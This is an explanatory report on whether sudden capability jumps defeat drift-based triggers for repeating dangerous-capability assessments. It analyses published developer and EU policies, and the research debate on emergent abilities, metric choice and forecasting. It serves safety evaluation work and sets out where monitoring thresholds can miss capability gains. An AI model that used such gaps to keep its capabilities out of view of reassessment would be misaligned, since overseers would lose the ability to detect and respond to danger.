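# Whether Sudden Capability Jumps Defeat Drift-Based Reassessment Triggers

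## Drift-based triggers and what they assume

A drift-based reassessment trigger is a rule for deciding when to repeat safety tests on an AI system that has changed since it was last tested. Developers of the most advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. Many systems keep changing after these tests. Developers train the model further, and users connect it to new tools. An agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may store notes from one job and use them in the next. After enough of these changes, the test results no longer describe the system in use.

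Suppose an agent maintains software for a company. When it was released, testers found that it could complete some steps of an attack on a corporate network but never a whole attack. Since then, the agent has saved several thousand notes on how networks fail, the operator has given it a scanning tool, and every few weeks the developer has fine-tuned the underlying model (trained it a little more) on records of successful jobs. Finding out whether the agent could now complete the attack requires *reassessment*, which here means repeating the dangerous-capability tests on a system that has already had them.

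A good assessment takes weeks of skilled work, so reassessing every night is impractical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the AI company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, required assessors to argue that they had mapped the likely routes to harm and to run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, using versions without the usual safety training. They also had to forecast how the results might change before the next round. Anthropic hoped to finish all this within about a month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a similar rulebook, includes attacks by human experts and biological laboratory studies among its more expensive checks.

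There is also some evidence that testing too often can make the tests worse. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this pace pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods.

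A *drift-based trigger* is the compromise. The operator chooses a *monitored metric* that is easy to track between assessments and records its value on the day of a full assessment. Automated checks then measure it at regular intervals, and a set amount of change from the recorded value triggers another full assessment. If the system is still safe, the operator records the new value and the checks resume. For the software agent, the metric might be its score on a standard set of programming problems, which a computer can mark in an hour.

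### When the trigger works

The operator ultimately cares about the *target capability*, the dangerous ability the trigger is meant to catch, rather than programming problems. In particular, the operator wants to know whether it has reached the *danger line*, the level at which the system needs stronger safeguards. The *safety margin* is the distance between the last measured level of the target capability and the danger line.

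A drift-based trigger sets off an alarm when a monitored metric M has moved by a set step d. It works only if the target capability C never rises by the safety margin m or more while M has moved by less than d. A *jump* here is a rise in C that violates this condition.

An alarm that sounds before the danger line can still sound too late. Testers need time to reassess, and engineers need time to put safeguards in place. Let τ be the interval between checks of M, and r the time that reassessment and response take together. Then the full condition is

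$$T_{\text{danger}} - T_{\text{drift}} \ge \tau + r$$

where $T_{\text{drift}}$ is the moment at which M has moved by d and $T_{\text{danger}}$ the moment at which C reaches the danger line. The τ appears because M may cross its step just after a check, so that the alarm waits for the next one. The time between the alarm and the arrival of the capability is the *lead time*, and it has to be at least r.

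In an invented example, the agent's attack skill is scored from 0 to 100, and the last assessment left a safety margin of 20 points. The programming score rises by 1 point a week, and past assessments suggest that attack skill rises by at most 3 points for each point of programming score. The agent could therefore reach the danger line in a little under seven weeks. If the trigger step is 5 points, the programming score crosses it after five weeks, which leaves about twelve days. If the operator checks the score only once a week, the alarm may come up to seven days late, leaving the testers as few as about five days for an assessment that would ideally take a month.

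A smaller step of 2 points would give the testers nearly four weeks, which is almost enough. But the alarm would then go off every two weeks and require a month of testing each time, so the operator would be back to the permanent reassessment that the trigger was meant to avoid. Many of these would be *false alarms*, raised on a system in which the dangerous capability never arrives.

The same trade-off in general form: if C rises by at most L points per point of M, and by at most v points per week, the trigger is safe whenever

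$$Ld + v(\tau + r) \le m.$$

If checks are weekly and testing and response take four weeks, the left side is 30 for the 5-point step and 21 for the 2-point step, both above the margin of 20.

The trigger's reliability depends almost entirely on L, which is how much the dangerous skill C can rise per unit change in the easy-to-measure metric M. The operator can't determine L from M alone, so they have to estimate it from earlier assessments, usually a handful, and assume the estimate still holds for a system that has since changed. If the estimate is somewhat off, a smaller step or a larger margin will cover the error. But if C can rise by the full margin m while M stays constant, no L exists and no step is small enough. Even checking M every hour won't help, because M doesn't change.

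### What "abrupt" means for a trigger

The condition involves two quantities and a checking interval, so "abrupt" can't describe the target capability alone. Suppose the software agent already solves 98% of programming problems. Its attack skill could climb steadily for a year while its programming score, with almost no room left to rise, hardly moves. That gradual climb would defeat the trigger completely. A metric that averages many skills can fail in the same way if a large gain in one skill coincides with small losses in the rest.

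Now suppose the operator connects a new tool that raises both scores overnight. The trigger still detects the jump, because M moves too. The only problem is that there may be no lead time, and an easy remedy is to test the tool before connecting it. No such remedy exists for the agent with the saturated programming score, because no particular event marks the change.

Researchers also use words like "sudden" and "emergent" for several different observations, which matter for a deployed agent in different ways. One comes from comparing models of different sizes. The literature calls an ability *emergent* when small models lack it, a larger one has it, and extrapolation from the small models did not predict it. Because the comparison is between separate models, it doesn't show any single system changing suddenly. It matters for the software agent when the operator replaces the underlying model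 with a larger one, which is a discrete and deliberate change.

Other researchers follow one network through its training and see accuracy stay flat for a long stretch before it rises sharply. The best-known example is *grokking*, in which accuracy on unseen data rises long after the network has fitted its training examples. This more closely resembles an agent that keeps training, though experimenters measure the rise in training steps, while an operator would measure it in days. A rise that takes a thousand steps might take an afternoon of fine-tuning or a month.

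Whether a capability gain looks sudden also depends on how testers score it. An *all-or-nothing metric* gives credit only for a fully correct answer or a completed task, so it can show a jump where a *continuous metric*, which gives partial credit such as the share of steps completed, shows a gradual rise. The choice of metric doesn't change the date on which the agent first becomes able to carry out the attack, so if that date defines the danger line, $T_{\text{danger}}$ stays the same. But it does affect whether testers can see the agent approaching that line, and therefore how well they can estimate m and L.

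### The rules that companies and regulators have written

The published rule that comes closest to the success condition is in the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels", its term for danger lines, in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. It measures progress in *effective compute*, a single number that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms, using the regular relationships researchers have found between these inputs and performance. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In a footnote, the company said it would design "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass before coming within one such interval of a critical level.

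If the assumptions hold, no model can pass a critical level between a clean result and the next test. If the critical level lies at effective compute E\*, the early warning tests flag every model from E\*/6 upward. When a model at effective compute E is not flagged, E must be below E\*/6, so the next round of tests, at 6E, is still below E\*.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that a dangerous capability appears at a definite level of compute, and that test designers can set the warning a safe distance below that level before any model has reached it. It also guarantees very little lead time, because a model tested just short of E\*/6 gets no flag and may be just short of E\* by the next round. Google DeepMind's answer was that it would put further development or deployment on hold if safeguards weren't ready, or add protocols such as more precise warning tests. A hold makes up for the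 short lead time by keeping the model from changing while safeguards are prepared. This is easy to picture for a model in training, but for an agent already working in a company, it means freezing the agent's memory and training, or withdrawing it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, contained a nearly textbook drift-based trigger. Anthropic first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute was measured by performance on automated tests in relevant domains, and a fourfold increase meant a performance gain equal to what four times the training compute would have given the baseline model. So M was a scaled test score and d was a factor of four. If a model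 met neither threshold, Anthropic required no further testing, though its Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

The six-month part of the trigger covers most of what happens to a system after release. Anthropic counted fine-tuning, better prompting and better agent software in calendar time because, as it admits in a footnote, it had no metric for their effect. A learning agent changes mainly in ways like these, so for such an agent the trigger is effectively a fixed time interval. That is adequate only if the agent improves by about the same amount every six months.

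Anthropic connected the step to the margin in one place. If an assessment put a model just barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase, so that d would shrink along with m. The 2023 policy also specified a sixfold buffer below the danger line. With a fourfold step, that buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for detection and response, which is a small but explicit allowance. Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024. Its stated reason, in the changelog to the 2026 policy, was that evaluation science was too immature for confident predictions of how large the buffer should be.

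That is reasonable to admit, but it's awkward for any numerical trigger, because a developer that doesn't know its safety margin has no principled way to choose a step.

Anthropic has since dropped the numerical triggers as well. Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds an off-cycle analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models in internal use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that one poses risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those it has analysed before. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly". It relies on staff to notice that a model is much stronger, and on the scheduled reports to cover whatever they miss. An agent that grows more capable through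 its own notes isn't a newly deployed model, so on a plain reading its new capabilities wouldn't be analysed until the next scheduled report.

If capabilities rise at a steady pace, experience will show whether a wait of three to six months is short enough. But Anthropic has given a reason to doubt that the pace will be steady. In 2024 it added a capability threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, reasoning that such systems could bring rapid and unpredictable progress that outpaces the company's ability to evaluate it. In the terms used above, v might rise sharply while τ and r stay the same.

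Google DeepMind's framework is still built around thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it now includes lower thresholds too. *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists versions from 1.0 to 3.1, the last dated 17 April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated for the new version, introduces "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to help spot less extreme risks sooner. A lower threshold gives earlier notice if a test catches the capability between the two thresholds, but none if the capability passes both between tests. How much the new levels help therefore depends on how far apart the thresholds are compared with how much a capability can increase between tests. The post gives no figures for either.

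The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* takes a broader approach. It is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 1.1 requires each company that signs to describe and justify the "trigger points" at which it will run additional lighter-touch evaluations. Measure 1.2 gives examples of how to define them: time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) and affordances (what the model can act on). Depending on the evaluation results, incident reports and post-release monitoring, the company widens its assessment or carries out a full one.

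Nearly everything on that list is an input to the system or a fact about its circumstances. A trigger based on inputs has an advantage over one based on test scores because it can fire before the capability exists. When the operator connects the scanning tool, the affordances change immediately, whatever happens to the programming score later. Relying on such a trigger means assuming that danger won't arise without a change in some input the company thought to list.

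Measure 4.1 of the chapter also requires signatories to include a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. Each company chooses the size of its margin, which must be appropriate for the risk.

Measure 7.6 requires a company to revisit its case for a model's safety when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case has been materially undermined. Examples include material changes in capability through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. When the company deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. This is the strongest provision in any of these rules because it removes the need for lead time. A company must also supply an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months,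 with some exceptions.

Fine-tuning the software agent is a deliberate change, so if it is material, the developer must assess it before release. The agent's accumulating notes are harder to classify, because no one at the developer decides on any particular note, and the chapter covers models, taking the surrounding software into account where it is reasonably foreseeable. The natural reading is that memory falls under the general standard, which allows a reasonable time after the company becomes aware of a problem. The purpose of a trigger is to make the company aware. The six-monthly update doesn't fully ensure this, because a company may skip it if the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last one, and in difficult cases only a fresh test would reveal that they had.

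OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar loop, with two tiers of testing. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability, each with a preset score that indicates a possible threshold crossing. "Deep dives" are resource-intensive studies that check the automated findings. The two tiers resemble a monitored metric and a full assessment, except that the automated tests run when a deployment needs approval. The framework covers every new frontier model and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as enabling fine-tuning or adding major features. It covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

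Someone has to notice the unexpected increase before the rule for measuring it applies. Under a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model falls below its "High" danger line, versions that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate it) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. This is quite a strong assumption about continuity under fine-tuning. It may well be right most of the time, but the rule offers little protection when it's wrong, because a gain that nobody suspects doesn't trigger a test.

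OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, adds a looser version of the trigger points in the EU code. OpenAI says it may "from time to time" run lighter evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The framework also describes a useful way to handle an uncertain margin. OpenAI has treated models as over a danger line when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. This in effect moves the danger line closer when C is uncertain.

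OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that, after internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. A few days is fast by the standards of these policies, and because Astra was unreleased, OpenAI could decide what to do before the public had access. If an agent is already deployed, the days spent evaluating it reduce the lead time.

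Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the technical safety of AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) calls the general assumption behind such rules "approximate continuity". Roughly, this means that modest increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort do not produce large jumps in general capabilities. If that holds, the next system will be only somewhat stronger than the present one, and most of what developers learn from testing the present one will apply to the next.

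Approximate continuity is a much easier assumption to accept than the one a trigger needs. It allows progress to be fast in calendar time as long as the inputs also grow quickly, whereas a trigger has to leave weeks for testing. It also concerns general capability, an average that can rise smoothly while one skill jumps. A deployed agent's notes and tools barely count as compute or research effort. The operator of the software agent could therefore accept approximate continuity and still not know whether a 5-point gain in programming score might come with a 20-point gain in skill at breaking into networks.

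## How the choice of metric makes or removes a jump

Much of the worry about capabilities that arrive without warning goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). This survey defined emergent abilities in the sense given above and collected dozens of examples from families of models that differ mainly in size. The graphs look much alike, with scores staying close to random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climbing steeply.

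Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many institutions. In one test, models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

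Experts can also misread a flat curve. In the Word in Context test, a model has to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

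If the software agent's attack skill follows a curve like these, its operator learns almost nothing from an assessment score near zero about how far the agent is from the danger line, which could be years or one update away.

### How smooth improvement becomes a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from the marking. Their argument starts with how a language model writes, which is one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit). Its *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Across many experiments, researchers have found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and his co-authors illustrate this with a power law, where N is the number of parameters, c is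 a positive constant and α is a negative one:

$$\text{loss}(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$$

The probability p of getting a single token right follows directly, and it rises just as smoothly:

$$p = e^{-\text{loss}} = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

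$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{k}$$

A marker who instead counts the wrong tokens will find about k(1 − p) of them, a number that falls linearly as p rises.

The table works through an invented family of models in which loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss | p | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 0.00001% | 11.0 |
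| 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 14% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 37% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 61% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 78% | 37% | 1.0 |

On a test of 100 questions with 20-token answers, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero and the third might get one or two right. The score would then rise sharply, although nothing special happens inside the models at that size. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jump to a combination of a metric that distorts the error rate, too few questions to detect very low scores, and too few large models to fill in the steep part of the curve.

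Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because each answer is a single choice and there is nothing to multiply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which the model has a continuous underlying score and the benchmark records only how often that score exceeds a threshold. A question flips from wrong to right when the correct option becomes the most probable one, however slightly. This explains a sudden jump on one question. But a whole benchmark jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size, which depends on the model and the questions as well as the marking.

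### Three tests of the explanation

The cleanest test used four versions of GPT-3 that Schaeffer and his co-authors could query, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers or add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they marked the answers all-or-nothing, scores on the longer ones showed the familiar jump as the models got larger. When they marked the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, the scores improved steadily instead.

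A larger set of test questions revealed that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. As answers grew longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^k predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

Since the outputs stay the same and only the scoring changes, this is good evidence that the scoring produced the jump. It's weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth, because there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next one down. Performance could change abruptly between those two sizes without the data showing it.

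Most of the other models in the debate were not open to outsiders, so the second test relied on published BIG-bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, the researchers calculated an emergence score by dividing the difference between the family's best and worst results by a typical difference between results at neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Multiple-choice grade and exact string match, which requires every token to be right, together accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities.

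That 92% should be compared with the share of BIG-bench tasks that use these two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The re-scoring of LaMDA is more convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they switched to the *Brier score*, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth.

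In the third test, the researchers set out to produce jumps in image-processing networks, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then made up a new metric that counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, and for certain cutoffs a sharp "ability" to rebuild images appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images but seemed to leap when they got credit only for classifying a whole sequence correctly. The same change in scoring also produced an apparent jump with handwritten digits.

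A metric can create a jump by itself, but this doesn't mean one created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and his co-authors explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have genuinely emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument in 2022, when they wrote that exact match might hide gradual gains. They checked six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump, and on all six, loss improved at model sizes where the score was still close to chance. But on three tasks that require written answers, they found a jump under every metric BIG-bench provided, including several that give partial credit.

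Partial credit doesn't guarantee a gradual score. One of BIG-bench's metrics, ROUGE-L-Sum, compares an answer with several reference texts and gives credit for the words they share in order. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. BLEU, another metric in the comparison, gives credit for matching runs of up to four words, so it depends roughly on p⁴, where p is the chance of getting each token right. An operator who monitors a partial-credit score therefore still has to check how it responds to small changes in the error rate.

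### A trigger on a 20-step task

Suppose an attack on a corporate network takes 20 steps. A software agent succeeds at each step with the same probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the attack is then p²⁰.

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

Suppose p was 0.80 at the last assessment and rises by one percentage point a week, and the operator has set the danger line at a 10% chance of completion. A trigger set to fire after a 5-point rise in p does so after five weeks, at p = 0.85, when the agent completes 3.9% of attempts. The agent reaches the danger line at p = 0.89, a little over nine weeks after the assessment, so the operator has about four weeks of lead time.

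Suppose the operator instead monitors completion and sets the trigger at a rise of 10 points. The trigger fires when the completion rate reaches about 11%, with p near 0.90, half a week after the agent crossed the danger line.

The continuous metric helps mainly because it lets testers see small changes. On paper, the second trigger could fire at the same moment as the first if it were set to a finer step of 2.7 points on completion. But if testers run 100 attempts, they should expect about one success at the start and four when the trigger is due to fire, a difference that chance can easily produce or hide. If they can start the agent at each step separately, the same effort yields 2,000 step results, and successes go from about 1,600 to about 1,700. Chance moves each of those counts by only 20 or so.

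The trigger can still fire too late. If the testers work quickly, find a completion rate of 3.9%, and reset the trigger at p = 0.85, the next alarm comes at p = 0.90, when the completion rate is 12% and the agent is already past the danger line. The first 5-point rise in p added 2.7 points to the completion rate, while the second added 8.3.

In the earlier notation, L is the most the target capability can rise per unit of the monitored metric. Here it is the slope of p^k:

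$$\frac{d(p^{k})}{dp} = k\,p^{k-1}$$

For 20 steps, the slope is 0.29 at p = 0.80 and 7.5 at p = 0.95, so an operator who estimated L from early assessments at p = 0.80 would have a value about 26 times too low at p = 0.95. But the slope never exceeds 20, so L exists, and an operator who knows that the task has 20 equally hard steps can calculate a safe trigger. This makes the case much easier to handle than a jump during which the monitored metric doesn't move at all.

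*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to task length. Under these assumptions, the longest task that an agent completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is its step accuracy. That is about 3 steps at p = 0.80, 7 at 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Most of the growth in task length comes from the last few points of step accuracy, which look like diminishing returns on a short test.

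Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explained published results on AI agents well. Under that assumption, every agent has a half-life, and its success rate falls exponentially with task length, much as p^k falls with k. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. It adds that success rates across tasks can't confirm this, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks produces the same apparent decline. If the risk does fall, an operator who measures p on the opening steps of an attack will underestimate how often the agent completes it.

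Steps of unequal difficulty are a more serious problem. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that a single step on which a model is consistently wrong makes success on the whole task practically impossible, even if the model does well on the other steps. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time on 19 steps and never on the twentieth, its average step success is 94%, but it never completes the attack. If a new tool or a saved note then raises success on the twentieth step to 99%, completion goes from zero to 82%. The 5-point trigger is not set off, because the average rises by slightly less than 5 points.

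This is a jump in the full sense defined earlier, even though the metric is continuous and gives partial credit. The average was the wrong summary. An operator who tracked the weakest step would have known all along that it alone kept the agent from reaching the danger line, and would have seen it go from 0% to 99%, though possibly with no lead time.

### Whether the all-or-nothing score is the one that counts

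Wei replied to the metric argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, the year after his survey. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but thinks this misses the point, because people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it's no use, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He imagines an athlete in training whose jump height increases gradually while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are like clearing several hurdles in a row.

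Both discuss ability, but the point also applies to harm. If an attacker completes only 19 steps of a 20-step attack on a company's network, the company may lose very little. If harm depends on completing the attack, the sharp curve describes the danger correctly.

But the completion rate for a single attempt can also make the danger look more remote than it is. At p = 0.80, the agent completes 1.2% of attempts. An attacker who can run it 100 times, with independent attempts and no penalty for failing, has a 69% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker might also take over whenever the agent gets stuck, in which case the agent's success rate on individual steps is closer to the relevant measure. The operator therefore needs to specify the attacker, the number of attempts and the amount of human help before judging whether the relevant curve is sharp. Under those assumptions, the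 last assessment may have left no safety margin.

Wei's other reply is harder to answer. He says a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the sharp one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. His team had found that loss improved while scores stayed flat, but they still couldn't predict from the small models when the scores would rise sharply. The curve might look continuous if someone trained models of every intermediate size, but he thinks the flat part would still not show where the rise begins.

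Barak adds that this might stay difficult because the p^k argument requires someone to have divided the task into steps, and people often don't know the right division until a model has solved the task. Developers may therefore predict their next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that continuous scores from small models now help to forecast performance on several standard benchmarks, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

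### From loss to accuracy

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went on to study why prediction remained so hard, now as part of a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the calculation that turns loss into a mark:

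1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, so that only those options count.
4. Give one mark if the correct option has the highest probability, and zero otherwise.

After each stage, they measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute across a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first stage. The second stage did not change rank correlations. The share fell to about 40% after the third stage and fell further after the fourth. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

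The score becomes harder to predict once the calculation includes the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

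A monitor that tracks the probability of the correct answer can therefore miss a change in accuracy. If the correct option stays at 0.40 while the leading wrong option falls from 0.45 to 0.35 and the other two absorb the difference, the model's answer changes from wrong to right but the tracked probability stays the same. Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily fix this. A shift between two wrong options changes whether the answer is marked correct only when one of them was competing with the correct option, so there is no reason to expect such shifts to cancel out.

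The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, but in the later study it correlated with compute about as poorly as the third-stage probabilities, because it too depends on the incorrect answer options. A metric can evidently be smooth enough to make a jump disappear from a graph and still be a poor basis for prediction.

Wei's team had found some evidence of the same mechanism. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at the size where scores rose. Loss on the correct answer alone wouldn't have shown the separation.

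It's not clear how much of this applies to agents. An agent that writes commands has no fixed list of options, so the third stage has no exact counterpart. But if the agent always takes its most probable action, it never executes a good command that ranks second. If it sometimes picks less probable actions at random, performance improves more gradually, because it occasionally executes the good command before that command becomes the most probable. For multiple-choice tests, the 2024 paper suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leaves open whether this can be done accurately enough.

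### Choosing the smooth metric in advance

Re-scoring old results can show that a smooth metric existed alongside a jump, but not that someone monitoring the system at the time would have chosen it. The researchers who re-scored GPT-3 and LaMDA already knew which abilities had jumped, and BIG-bench gave them dozens of metrics to choose from. Schaeffer and his co-authors warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some apparent jumps will turn up by chance. Having so many combinations also makes it easier to find a smooth curve once researchers know which abilities to examine.

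Edit distance and the Brier score are fairly obvious choices, and a careful monitor could well have picked them for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A network attack is harder to score this way, because there may be many ways to break in and no correct text against which to count wrong tokens.

Loss is a candidate metric because it needs no list of steps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that, when the training data stay fixed, models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even across different sizes and architectures. But a developer who fine-tunes the software agent on records of its own jobs changes the data every few weeks, which is when the operator would need the relationship to hold. Lourie and colleagues also note that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in how task scores grow with scale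 but don't eliminate it.

Some sharp changes also remain however researchers score them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases but not others. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switching during training even when researchers score by probabilities.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a fairer test of the metric argument. Researchers would score a benchmark with both a continuous and an all-or-nothing metric, then fit the continuous curve using only models too small to show the jump. From that curve they would predict the model size at which the all-or-nothing score will jump, and check the prediction against the results. A break in the continuous curve itself would count as evidence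 of a real discontinuity.

The operator of the software agent could do something similar between assessments by listing the steps of the attack, measuring success on each, and predicting the completion rate in the next full assessment. A few accurate predictions would give them some reason to trust their estimate of L. A completion rate well above the prediction would suggest that the agent recovers from errors or has found a route into the network that isn't on the operator's list. In the second case, success on the listed steps could have stayed the same while the agent learned the other route.

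## Forecasting sudden gains across model sizes

The operator's list of attack steps may always omit a route, so a forecast that doesn't need such a list would be valuable. Wei and colleagues thought that extrapolating from smaller models couldn't predict sudden gains. Several groups have since tried to predict them using only models too weak to show the gain. They have had some success, but mostly on tasks that larger models could already do, and only when the stronger model used about two to four times the training compute of the weaker ones.

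### Counting rare successes

A standard test often gives a model one try at each question, so it can't distinguish a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 from complete inability. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, suspected that many small models with a score of zero had low but steadily rising pass rates. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r are correct. If that takes K answers, the estimated pass rate is r/K. In practice they set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after very many answers, such as 100,000.

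To turn these estimates into a forecast, they assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law when models grow. Multiplying the token probabilities, as in the p^k argument, gives the pass rate of a model with N parameters:

$$PU(N) \approx \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

Here c and α are positive constants. Plotting log(−log PU) against log N gives a straight line, which researchers can fit to small models and extend to larger ones.

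Suppose one model answers correctly 0.01% of the time, and a model ten times larger 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the pass rate has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in size, the pass rate rises to 10% and then 32%. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the four models would get about 0, 1, 10 and 32 right. Anyone who had measured the first two pass rates precisely could have predicted the other two, even though the scores look like a jump.

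Hu and colleagues trained one series of models on computer code and another on a mixture of code and general text, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted their curves to the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast how the largest would perform. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and two BIG-bench tasks.

| Task and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a curve for each question |
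|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
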